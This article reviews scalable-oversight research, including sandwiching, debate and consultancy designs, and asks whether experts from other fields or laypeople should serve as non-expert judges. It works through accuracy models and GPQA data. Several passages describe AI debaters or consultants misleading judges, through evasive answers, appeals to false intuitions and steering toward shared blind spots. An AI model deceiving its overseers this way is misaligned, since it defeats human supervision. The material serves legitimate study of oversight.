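# Experts from other fields or laypeople: who should play the non-expert in AI oversight experiments

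## Why oversight experiments need people to play the non-expert

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Researchers test a proposed method by having people who know less than the AI system use it, then counting how often those people reach the right answer. For this non-expert role, some research groups recruit scientists with doctorates in other fields, while others recruit people with no training in the subject or take whoever is available on an online work platform.

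### Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) divides tasks into three kinds. People can do the first kind themselves, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn by imitating them. They cannot do the second kind but can judge the result. For example, few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one. With the third and hardest kind, people cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

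In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings produces answers that merely sound true.

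If researchers tried an oversight method on a task of this hardest kind, they couldn't tell whether it worked, because nobody has the right answers to score the resulting judgements against. They could wait for the mistakes to cause damage in the outside world, but the research is meant to prevent that damage.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can get around this problem by recreating it on a task where the supervisors cannot check the answers but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design in detail and reports a first, simplified trial.

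1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert. The model's ability lies between the two groups, hence the name.
2. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but it does not reliably produce good answers when someone simply asks for them.
3. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. They work with the model, using whatever oversight method is under test, until they are convinced that its answers are good. They may not consult the experts, nor anything the experts have written.
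4. Only then do the experts come in, to assess how well the non-experts did.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice, an example they take from Cotra. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician could read, but also from much outdated research and many uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. Clinicians would grade the result at the end.

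Steps 3 and 4 form two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, the researchers learn from the experts' verdict, revise the oversight method and start again. The researchers hope to find a method that succeeds the first time through the inner loop, because a real supervisor of a superhuman system would have no outer loop. The experts also have to stay away until the end, because any hint from them would be help that the real supervisor will not have.

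In practice, researchers relax the design. Bowman and colleagues let their participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and they scored the answers against an existing answer key, with no experts present. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. They acknowledge that this removed one of the hard parts of the problem, recognising without feedback when a method has become reliable enough to use.

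An answer key can replace the experts fairly easily, but the non-experts are harder to replace. Burns and colleagues used small models as the weak supervisors of large ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges, which let them run about five million model calls across nine tasks, a scale that no study with human judges could approach. But weak models and people may make different kinds of mistakes, which Burns and colleagues list as a limitation of their set-up. Kenton and colleagues also leave open whether humans could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman system. There is some direct evidence that human and model judges differ. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave both the same kind of task, and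 the humans were more accurate under every method tried. Results with model judges therefore don't establish how well people would do.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Three methods recur in these experiments. In each, a judge (a person or a weaker model) must decide whether an AI system's answer is right, and does so by reading arguments and then picking an answer. A holiday question adapted from Irving and colleagues shows how the methods differ. Suppose the judge must choose between Alaska and Bali for a trip a month away. Bali is the better destination, but the traveller has no passport, and the ordinary passport service would take too long. An expedited service takes two weeks, so Bali is the right answer. The judge knows nothing about passport offices.

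In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, such as where the judge should go on vacation. The one defending Alaska says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the one defending Bali replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could not have supplied either point, but now has both. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments have to test whether this holds in a given setting. It depends on the honest side finding the refutation, because the judge would choose Alaska if the system defending Bali never thought of expedited service.

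Consultancy uses a single AI system, the consultant, and the researchers randomly assign it an answer to defend, so it argues for Bali half the time and Alaska the other half. When it argues for Alaska, it brings up the slow passport office, and no opponent mentions the faster service. The judge can ask questions ("is there any way to speed it up?"), but the consultant's instructions are to persuade, and it may answer evasively. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone and unreliable expert faces a rater who cannot check its claims.

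In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. If that answer is Bali, the judge hears a case for Bali and correctly agrees. But if the consultant has overlooked expedited service, the judge hears a sincere-sounding case for Alaska and has no counterargument to weigh against it.

Deference, meaning accepting the AI system's answer without an independent reason to think it right, leads to very different scores under these last two methods. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant's own choice was correct on 84% of the text-only questions with no hidden article. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore score 84% in open consultancy and 50% in ordinary consultancy, with the same model and the same questions.

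Researchers disagree about which version makes the fairer comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak, and recommends the open version. The open version is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the typical overseer of a deployed system as one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But the open version makes groups of judges harder to compare, because a discerning judge can do better than a deferential one only when the consultant is wrong. A consultant that is right 84% of the time is wrong on about one question in six.

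### Three ways to make a judge weaker

All these experiments need an expertise gap, a difference between what the judge and the AI system can know or work out about the question. Researchers can create this gap in three ways.

Experimenters can make someone a non-expert by withholding information. Michael and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the text. Because the stories are fiction, outside knowledge was useless, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%, close to a coin toss. Most of the participants came from a university debate team, so they had plenty of practice in weighing arguments but were still non-experts on the story. The weakness of this approach is that handing over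 the text would close the gap, whereas a superhuman system's advantages will presumably include better reasoning and wider knowledge, which nobody can hand over. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism and therefore add tasks in mathematics, coding and logic.

Researchers can also choose judges who lack the training to answer a question even when they see everything the AI system sees. Bowman and colleagues did this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Researchers can use the same set of questions to create either kind of gap. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, both with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and with no article.

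Researchers can also limit time or tools. In their second task, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any fluent, college-educated reader could answer these questions with enough time, so only the time limit made the participants non-experts. A ban on web searches similarly takes away a tool the judge would normally use.

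The gap depends on whom the researchers recruit only in the second approach, where it consists of what people have never learned. A professor knows no more than anyone else about a story that has been withheld from her. People still differ under the other two approaches. In the timed reading task, one participant scored 89% without help, apparently because of a talent for speed-reading, while the other four averaged 49%. But in those approaches the researchers create the gap and can widen or narrow it at will.

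### Two scales for placing the candidates

The terms "expert" and "non-expert" cover both knowledge of a question's subject and general skill in reasoning and research, which are better considered separately. The general skill includes following a long argument, noticing a step that does not follow, and knowing what to look up and how far to trust it. The candidate pools, meaning the groups from which a study might draw its judges, compare roughly as follows:

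| Pool | Knowledge of the subject | General skill in reasoning and research |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in the subject | High | Usually high |
| Adjacent expert: doctoral-level training in a different field | Low to moderate, depending on how close the fields are | Usually high |
| Layperson: no advanced training in the subject or a related one | Low | Anywhere from low to high |
| Crowdworker: recruited through an online work platform | Unspecified | Unspecified |

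The second column of ratings includes the word "usually" because a doctorate is evidence of general skill but doesn't measure it. The adjacent expert's place on the first scale also depends on the question. A chemist judging a question in molecular biology has a lot of relevant background. A historian judging the same question also fits the definition of an adjacent expert, but belongs with the laypeople on subject knowledge.

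The last row differs from the others because "crowdworker" describes how someone was recruited, which doesn't determine their position on either scale. Someone with a doctorate in physics who does paid tasks through a platform is a crowdworker, but is also an adjacent expert on a genetics question. A comparison between "experts from other fields" and "crowdworkers" may therefore compare two overlapping groups.

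Studies can select crowdworkers in opposite ways, so the label "crowdworkers" is a poor guide to how capable the judges are. Bowman and colleagues hired ten participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each task. On each task, one of the five beat the model's best result without help. On the exam questions that person scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the other four, which the researchers attributed to an unusual talent for trivia. They excluded both high scorers from the results because someone who outperforms the model is not a non-expert in the sense that sandwiching requires. The reasoning is sound, but they acknowledge that it removed the people for whom the model's help was least likely to make a difference, which made the experiment less able to detect cases in which assistance fails. Khan and colleagues also recruited through a platform, but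 they removed the weakest candidates, keeping the 21 of 30 who did best on a test of how well they agreed with other judges and explained their decisions.

### Three yardsticks for success

Studies report the success of an oversight method in three main ways. In an invented example, judges get 50% of questions right alone, the model gets 65% alone, judges using the method get 75%, and experts get 90%.

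Judges score 25 points higher with the method than without any help from the AI system. This gain over unaided accuracy shows whether the method helped the judges, but not whether they were needed, since they would have gained 15 points just by copying the model.

If the judges' advantage over the model alone is zero or negative, the researchers could have dropped the judges and used the model's answers alone. The size of this advantage depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers out of the model. In the exam-question task of Bowman and colleagues, the judges led by 18 points when the model answered a plain prompt and by 10 when the researchers used their best prompting technique.

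The third yardstick, the share of the gap recovered, sets the gain against the most that it could have been:

share of the gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

With the invented figures, this is 25 ÷ 40, or about 63%. A value of 1 means the judges reached expert level, 0 means the method did not change their performance, and a negative value means it made them worse. Burns and colleagues use a ratio of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", for strong models trained on labels from weak ones.

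Unaided accuracy is in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so a change of judges affects both. The expert figure also needs checking, because it often comes from outside the experiment. Khan and colleagues took their figure of 89% for human readers with full access to the text from the people who built the question set. The 90% that Bowman and colleagues cite for their exam questions is an earlier paper's estimate for a hypothetical committee of experts. If the experts in the invented example had scored 85% instead of 90%, the share recovered would have risen from 63% to 71%, even if the judges' answers stayed the same.

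## The arguments for each choice, and a simple model of what it changes

A sandwiching experiment is useful only if its judges resemble the people who will supervise systems more capable than themselves. The main argument for using adjacent experts is that those supervisors will be skilled, while the main argument for using laypeople is that the AI system will be far ahead of its supervisors.

### The case for adjacent experts

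Developers can choose who supervises their AI systems. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe this part of AI safety as engineering. Someone building an oversight system can train the judges and drop those who judge badly, while a psychologist who studies everyday behaviour has to study people as they are. A company will presumably look for capable people to check an AI system's work on drug design.

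Even capable people will have to oversee AI work they don't fully understand. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that the best human experts know only a narrow area, while future systems will work on problems too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify. A cardiologist reviewing a treatment plan that also draws on toxicology and statistics is an adjacent expert for most of the plan.

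The supervisor's general skill may also decide whether a method works at all. Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have come up with, and gives up a mistaken belief once a debater exposes it, whereas a weak judge accepts whatever fits their biases, so the debaters learn to supply it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, since the threshold could differ widely between questions. But if real supervisors will be above such a threshold, a trial with judges below it could lead researchers to discard a method that works.

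The argument also depends on a less secure premise than its others, that a doctorate in another field gives someone the skill to judge arguments without knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell distinguish this skill from knowledge and cite evidence that expertise often fails to carry over to other domains. They think the ability to evaluate arguments might still carry over, but they leave that question to experiments.

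The most serious objection to using adjacent experts is that they know too much about the subject. A chemist judging a question in molecular biology knows what a control group is for and which concentrations are plausible, which helps her spot mistakes that AI systems still make. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (2026) concluded that judges' knowledge of things the models did not know had probably contributed to earlier positive results. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Defenders of adjacent experts can reply that researchers can measure this knowledge beforehand and allow for it, or recruit from more distant fields, but would find it much harder to give a judge years of practice in weighing evidence.

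Developers might also not find enough supervisors with doctorates. Irving and Askell could not rule out that alignment would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. If developers had to rely on people without doctorates, the typical supervisor would be less skilled than the argument assumes.

### The case for laypeople

A system far more capable than people would exceed its supervisor in knowledge, reasoning and probably persuasion. An expert from an adjacent field may know less than today's AI systems about one subject but match them in general reasoning. If researchers want a gap in all three, they have to recruit people who are much less capable than the system overall.

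Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose their set-up for a similar reason. They used a strong model as debater and less capable judges, rather than hiding a text from the judges, because this captures a broader advantage than access to a document, including persuasion. Their human judges were non-experts, and the questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant produced no significant change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Non-experts can therefore benefit from debate across a wide capability gap, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

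Oversight seems to get harder as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. So a good result with judges who are only slightly behind may not extend to judges who are far behind.

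Laypeople also provide a more cautious test. If a method works with them, it will probably work with more skilled judges too, whereas success with experts from adjacent fields could be due to the experts' own skill. But failure with those experts is strong evidence against a method, while laypeople may fail only because they are too weak as judges.

That last possibility is also the main objection to using them. Irving and Askell require that the judge be able to check some facts, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. In their example, no judge could usefully decide a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Someone who has never programmed is in nearly the same position when two debaters disagree about what a line of code does, whereas a real supervisor of a superhuman programmer could at least read the code. Recruiting weaker people widens the gap, but may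 also remove abilities that real supervisors would have.

One reply is that researchers can often help a layperson follow the discussion by changing the procedure, without finding a more knowledgeable judge. Irving and Askell describe informal debates among people at OpenAI, with experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and non-experts as judges. In one debate, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout, including what a quantum computer is. Every judge identified the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. These are anecdotes, and people at an AI company probably have more general skill than most laypeople.

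### Selecting people for how well they judge

Irving and Askell propose looking directly for people who judge arguments well. They draw an analogy with the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope researchers could similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges" for debate.

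Researchers could identify good judges by comparing each candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts. Ideally, the filter would need no answer key, because real oversight has none, but researchers would need one at first to test whether the filter works. Khan and colleagues used this kind of filter, keeping the candidates who agreed best with other judges. Filtering by agreement may remove someone who is right when the majority is wrong.

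Irving and Askell also warn that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill at judging. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. This suggests that the judge could also be a layperson who knows nothing about the subject but evaluates arguments well. The analogy with forecasting is limited, however, because world events don't adapt to mislead a forecaster the way a trained debater might adapt to mislead a judge.

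### A model with two numbers

A simple model shows how knowledge and judgement affect the results. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The judge knows the right answer to a fraction k of the questions. On the rest, the judge guesses when working alone, and picks correctly with probability q after using the oversight method. Then:

unaided accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

assisted accuracy = k + (1 − k) × q

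Subtracting one from the other gives the gain, (1 − k) × (q − ½). More knowledge reduces the gain, because the method can help on fewer questions.

In the invented cases below, the AI system alone is right 75% of the time and experts are right 95% of the time.

| Judge | k | q | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Gain | Advantage over the AI alone | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
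| Layperson | 0 | 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 25 points | None | 56% |
| Adjacent expert | 0.3 | 0.75 | 65% | 82.5% | 17.5 points | 7.5 points | 58% |
| Skilled layperson | 0 | 0.85 | 50% | 85% | 35 points | 10 points | 78% |

The layperson and the adjacent expert judge equally well, since q is 0.75 for both. But a study with laypeople would report a large gain and no advantage over the AI system, while a study with adjacent experts would report a smaller gain and a clear advantage. Readers might conclude that the method lets people outperform the AI system in one case but not the other, when the only difference is that the adjacent expert already knew 30% of the answers.

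These two judges recover nearly the same share of the gap, and the shares would be identical if the experts were always right. The gap would then be 1 minus unaided accuracy, or (1 − k) ÷ 2, and dividing the gain by this gives 2q − 1, which does not depend on k. With experts at 95%, knowledge raises the share, and the distortion grows as judges approach expert level. A judge with k = 0.8 and the same q of 0.75 would go from 90% to 95% and recover the entire gap, despite judging no better than the layperson.

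### Separating knowledge from judgement

The adjacent expert and the skilled layperson both beat the AI system, but the expert does so by using knowledge that a better AI system would also have. The layperson does so by telling good arguments from bad ones on questions she could not answer alone, which is the skill scalable oversight needs.

Removing the questions that a judge already knows separates the effect of prior knowledge (k) from that of skill in using assistance (q). On the remaining questions, everyone's unaided accuracy is 50% and their assisted accuracy equals q. The adjacent expert's assisted accuracy drops from 82.5% to 75% and no longer beats the AI system's, while the skilled layperson's stays at 85%. Researchers can also estimate k and q from average unaided and assisted accuracy across all questions. For the adjacent expert, k is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and q is (0.825 − 0.3)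 ÷ 0.7 = 0.75.

Known questions are hard to identify because a lucky guess looks like knowledge. The adjacent expert gets 65% of the questions right alone, with 30 points coming from knowledge and 35 from luck. Dropping every question she gets right would therefore discard more guesses than knowledge. If she has any false beliefs, they would also be over-represented in the remaining questions. Asking how confident she is or why she chose her answer would help separate knowledge from luck.

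Even q measures more than judgement. In open consultancy, a judge who always defers to an AI system that is right 75% of the time has a q of 0.75, so *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique to verify the answer or simply takes it as testimony. Khan and colleagues found less variation between human judges in debate than in consultancy, so the choice of judges may affect some oversight methods more than others.

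### What the model assumes

The calculation treats several things as independent that may not be.

- **The AI system never talks judges out of what they know.** If the adjacent expert abandoned a tenth of her known answers and got those questions wrong, her assisted accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 79.5%.
- **The AI system is equally accurate on the questions a judge knows and on those she doesn't.** Both may find the same questions easy. If the AI system were right on 90% of the questions the adjacent expert knows, it would have to be right on only about 69% of the others to average 75%. After removing the known questions, researchers therefore have to recalculate the AI system's accuracy as well.
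- **Knowledge does not affect q.** In practice, someone who knows half of what a question requires can probably check an argument better. Removing the questions she can answer outright does not remove this help.
- **Judges who don't know the answer have no leaning either way.** The judges in the debate experiment of Carro and colleagues started at 41.3%, which would make k negative. The researchers had arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. False beliefs need a term of their own, because a judge who holds one starts out worse than a coin toss.

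### Random and systematic errors

The model also doesn't account for whether judges make mistakes on the same questions. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 84% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 97% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong about the same quarter of the questions, the majority is right 75% of the time however many judges vote. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which implies that majority votes make weakly good judgements better and weakly bad ones worse. For example, if each judge has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority of eleven independent judges is right about 25% of the time.

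Hilton and Irving (2025), writing for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), add this distinction to the theory of debate. In their model, a checking procedure can consult a human judge whose answers are partly random. The procedure can overcome random errors by asking the same question often enough. If the judge is systematically wrong about a question, repeating it doesn't help, so the procedure has to ask different questions that avoid the error. For example, people who misread probabilities may do better when asked how many patients out of 1,000 recover.

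Because nobody knows in advance where all the systematic errors are, Hilton and Irving explore the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. They let the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The claim is accepted only if the argument for it holds up wherever the errors may be.

It is hard to say which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. The alignment team at UK AISI makes a similar point in its research agenda about guarantees from learning theory, which treat the remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case an advanced AI system controls where they fall. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to finding a "bug"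 in the human judge. One small error that all judges share can therefore be more dangerous than many scattered ones.

It is unclear which pool is more prone to shared errors. Laypeople probably lose track of the argument more often, and at different points, which would make their mistakes more varied. But they also share popular misconceptions. Michael and colleagues examined wrong verdicts and often found that the judge had missed a clear argument, but also that the dishonest side had appealed to the judge's false intuition. Even inattention may cause shared errors if everyone skims the same dense passage. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error.

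Adjacent experts should make fewer slips, but people with the same training may share its blind spots. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a possible case of this among experts in their own field. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page or product, predicted the results of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. The paper attributes the vote's failure to shared errors. However, a majority vote of fifteen independent random guesses would also be right about half the time, so this result alone does not show that the experts shared blind spots.

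Voting worked better for the non-experts of Carro and colleagues. With weighted votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest for any of their methods with human judges. This gain of 19.5 points was slightly larger than the 16.3 points for single judges. That may be because some of the errors were scattered, but the difference is too small to be sure. Their panel experiments, which used language models as well as people, also suggest that variety matters. When panels without diversity discussed a question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

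A pool of forty physicists may thus share more errors than forty scientists from many disciplines, though both groups are adjacent experts. Weighting votes by confidence may also help, but not reliably. Confident verdicts were more accurate in the debates of Carro and colleagues, but the A/B-test practitioners were right on only 49.3% of their high-confidence predictions.

### Ruling out an answer from one's own field

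Specialists can also help with questions they cannot answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues use such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy when nobody has the full set of correct answers.

Their method applies to questions with K options, each belonging to a different field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the option from that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, they know the correct answer; otherwise, they rule out that option and count how often the AI system had picked it.

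The estimate follows in a few steps. Let A be the AI system's accuracy.

1. When the AI system is right, which happens with probability A, it never picks the ruled-out option, because specialists rule out only wrong answers.
2. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The random choice of specialist makes each of these equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the two match with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1).
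3. The AI system therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate r = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

With four options, an AI system that picks the ruled-out one 8% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1) × (avoidance rate) − (K − 2), where the avoidance rate is how often the AI system avoids the ruled-out option. Replacing the avoidance rate with 1 − r gives 1 − (K − 1) × r, the form used in the example.

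Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of n correct answers, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2) ÷ A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.7 times as many for four options and 75% accuracy, and 71 times as many for sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

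Yin and colleagues tested the formula on question sets with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from samples of 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0% over three runs, but their standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates from 300 correct answers. The method did worst on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among sixteen industries. The model's estimated accuracy was 19.4% using correct answers for a sample and 10.8% using ruled-out options alone, and the second estimate had a typical standard deviation of more than 16 points within a run.

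Combining both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, worked better. On medical abstracts sorted by disease type, it reduced the typical within-run standard deviation from 0.96 points with correct answers alone to 0.73. The researchers also used ruled-out options to score candidate designs in an automated search for better AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

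Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options in these experiments from the known answers, without using specialists, so the results support the statistics but do not show how reliably real specialists would rule out options. Suppose specialists wrongly reject one in ten of the cases that do belong to their field, and make no other errors. With four options, an AI system that is right 75% of the time would appear to be right only about 69% of the time, because some of its correct answers would count against it. Yin and colleagues mention biased or uncertain specialists and overlapping fields as problems for later work.

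The method also depends on questions whose possible answers divide neatly among fields. Diagnosis often has this form, and so does debugging large software, where each team of engineers can say whether the fault is in its own component. A question within molecular biology usually doesn't, because all the possible answers belong to that field and a chemist has none to rule out.

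## Who the non-experts were in published experiments

The clearest example of experts from adjacent fields playing the non-expert comes from GPQA, a set of science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023 and that Kenton and colleagues used in some of their debates. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that a capable outsider could not find the answers by searching the web.

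To check this, the researchers gave the questions to experts in the relevant field and to highly skilled non-experts from other fields. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect.

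The non-experts answered alone, with no AI arguments to judge. GPQA therefore supplies unaided accuracy and expert accuracy, two of the three numbers needed to calculate the share of the gap recovered. Anyone testing an oversight method has to measure the third, the non-experts' accuracy with that method, and choose between the two expert figures. A method that raised these non-experts' accuracy from 34% to 50% would recover 52% of the gap if expert accuracy is taken as 65%, but only 40% if it is taken as 74%.

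On four-option questions, someone who knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. The outsiders' 34% corresponds to a k of 0.12, and the experts' 65% to a k of 0.53. So after half an hour's work, a skilled outsider did about as well as someone who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest. Adjacent experts clearly didn't know too much about the subject on these questions, though that is the main objection to using them. But the question writers had deliberately made the questions hard for such people, who would presumably have done much better on ordinary questions from a neighbouring field.

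### How filtering lowers the non-experts' score

Developers usually test new models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, which publishes evaluations of language models, these are questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. This is a sensible way to find hard questions with clear answers. It also caps the non-experts' score at 33%, whatever their ability, because no more than a third of them could be right on any question.

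The effect is large enough to push a group's score below chance. If three people guessed on every question, about 84% of the questions would pass the non-expert half of the filter, and the three would score 17% on those questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If each person instead had a 34% chance of getting each question right, the three would score 20% on the questions that pass. A new group of equally able people would still score 34% on the same questions.

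Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of a low score on a filtered set reflects real difficulty, and a new group would score somewhere in between. But if an experimenter used the filtered figure as unaided accuracy in the second example, judges with a worthless oversight method would score 34% and appear to have gained 14 points. The experimenter has to measure unaided accuracy again, with the judges who will take part. The filter also raises the experts' score, so the 65% for the full set does not apply to Diamond either.

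Researchers can apply the same kind of filter to a model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets for testing whether people or models can find errors in reasoning. One uses 319 medical exam questions, selected so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the official answers. Clinicians then worked on the questions with web access, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. Their agreement with the official answers ranged from about 51% to 59%.

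That puts the model well below the clinicians, but only because of how the researchers chose the questions. On 97 of the 319, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed the question picked the official answer. Some of these questions may be hard. Others may have a wrong official answer, or one that reflects American practice, while most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. Choosing questions that a good model gets wrong will also bring in questions with faulty official answers.

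### What happens to GPQA as models improve

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, just above the non-experts and far below the experts, which is the order sandwiching requires. However, Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA and report anecdotally that models of that generation lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively.

Later models have improved substantially, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* notes, so they can presumably argue about these questions better. But once a model outperforms the experts, its ability no longer falls between theirs and that of the non-experts. A model that got 95% of the Diamond questions right would make only about ten errors, so judges in open consultancy would have few chances to do better than if they simply deferred to it.

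Some of those ten might not be errors, because the answer key itself may be wrong. Recchia and colleagues hired experts to check the Diamond questions, and these experts disagreed with the question writers often enough that the researchers marked seven questions as unreliable. GPQA remains usable for sandwiching with a model that scores between the non-experts and the experts. Once a model outscores the experts, a debate experiment can still assign one side a wrong answer, but it is no longer sandwiching.

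The meaning of "non-expert" also changed when researchers reused the questions. Recchia and colleagues asked 20 validators, 17 of whom had doctorates in a relevant field, to write or improve flawed solutions that would fool a non-expert. Their instructions defined a non-expert as someone with limited training in biology, chemistry or physics. Ideally, the errors would also mislead people with some training, even if they had time to search the web. The people who originally failed these questions were specialists with far more scientific training than that definition suggests, so a debate experiment that uses the new solutions with laypeople should not use the specialists' scores as its measure of unaided accuracy.

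### Experienced judges who had not read the story

For their debates about science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues wanted people who reason well but know nothing about the question. They hired 30 workers through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning, which Pareto assessed through referrals and its own vetting. They did not require a degree. The workers earned $35 an hour, including during training.

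Training lasted a week. Each worker judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles, half in debates and half in consultancies, and saw the correct answer after each verdict. The researchers chose these questions because they did not want anyone to learn from the answers to the hard story questions planned for later. In a second week, the workers judged 24 of the hard questions without seeing any answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low-quality.

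This left 21 judges. The researchers checked accuracy only afterwards, and ranking the workers by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. That is encouraging for Irving and Askell's idea of finding good judges without an answer key.

The 21 participants also spent an hour or two on a game that teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy. The researchers had earlier tried to teach this by showing each worker a score that rewarded well-judged confidence, but many concluded that the best way to raise it was to claim maximum confidence every time.

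Over the next five weeks, the judges gave another 2,362 verdicts, about 112 each, while the researchers adjusted the set-up. By the final test they had a lot of practice at judging AI arguments, but they still knew nothing about each new story, because the researchers never gave anyone the same story twice.

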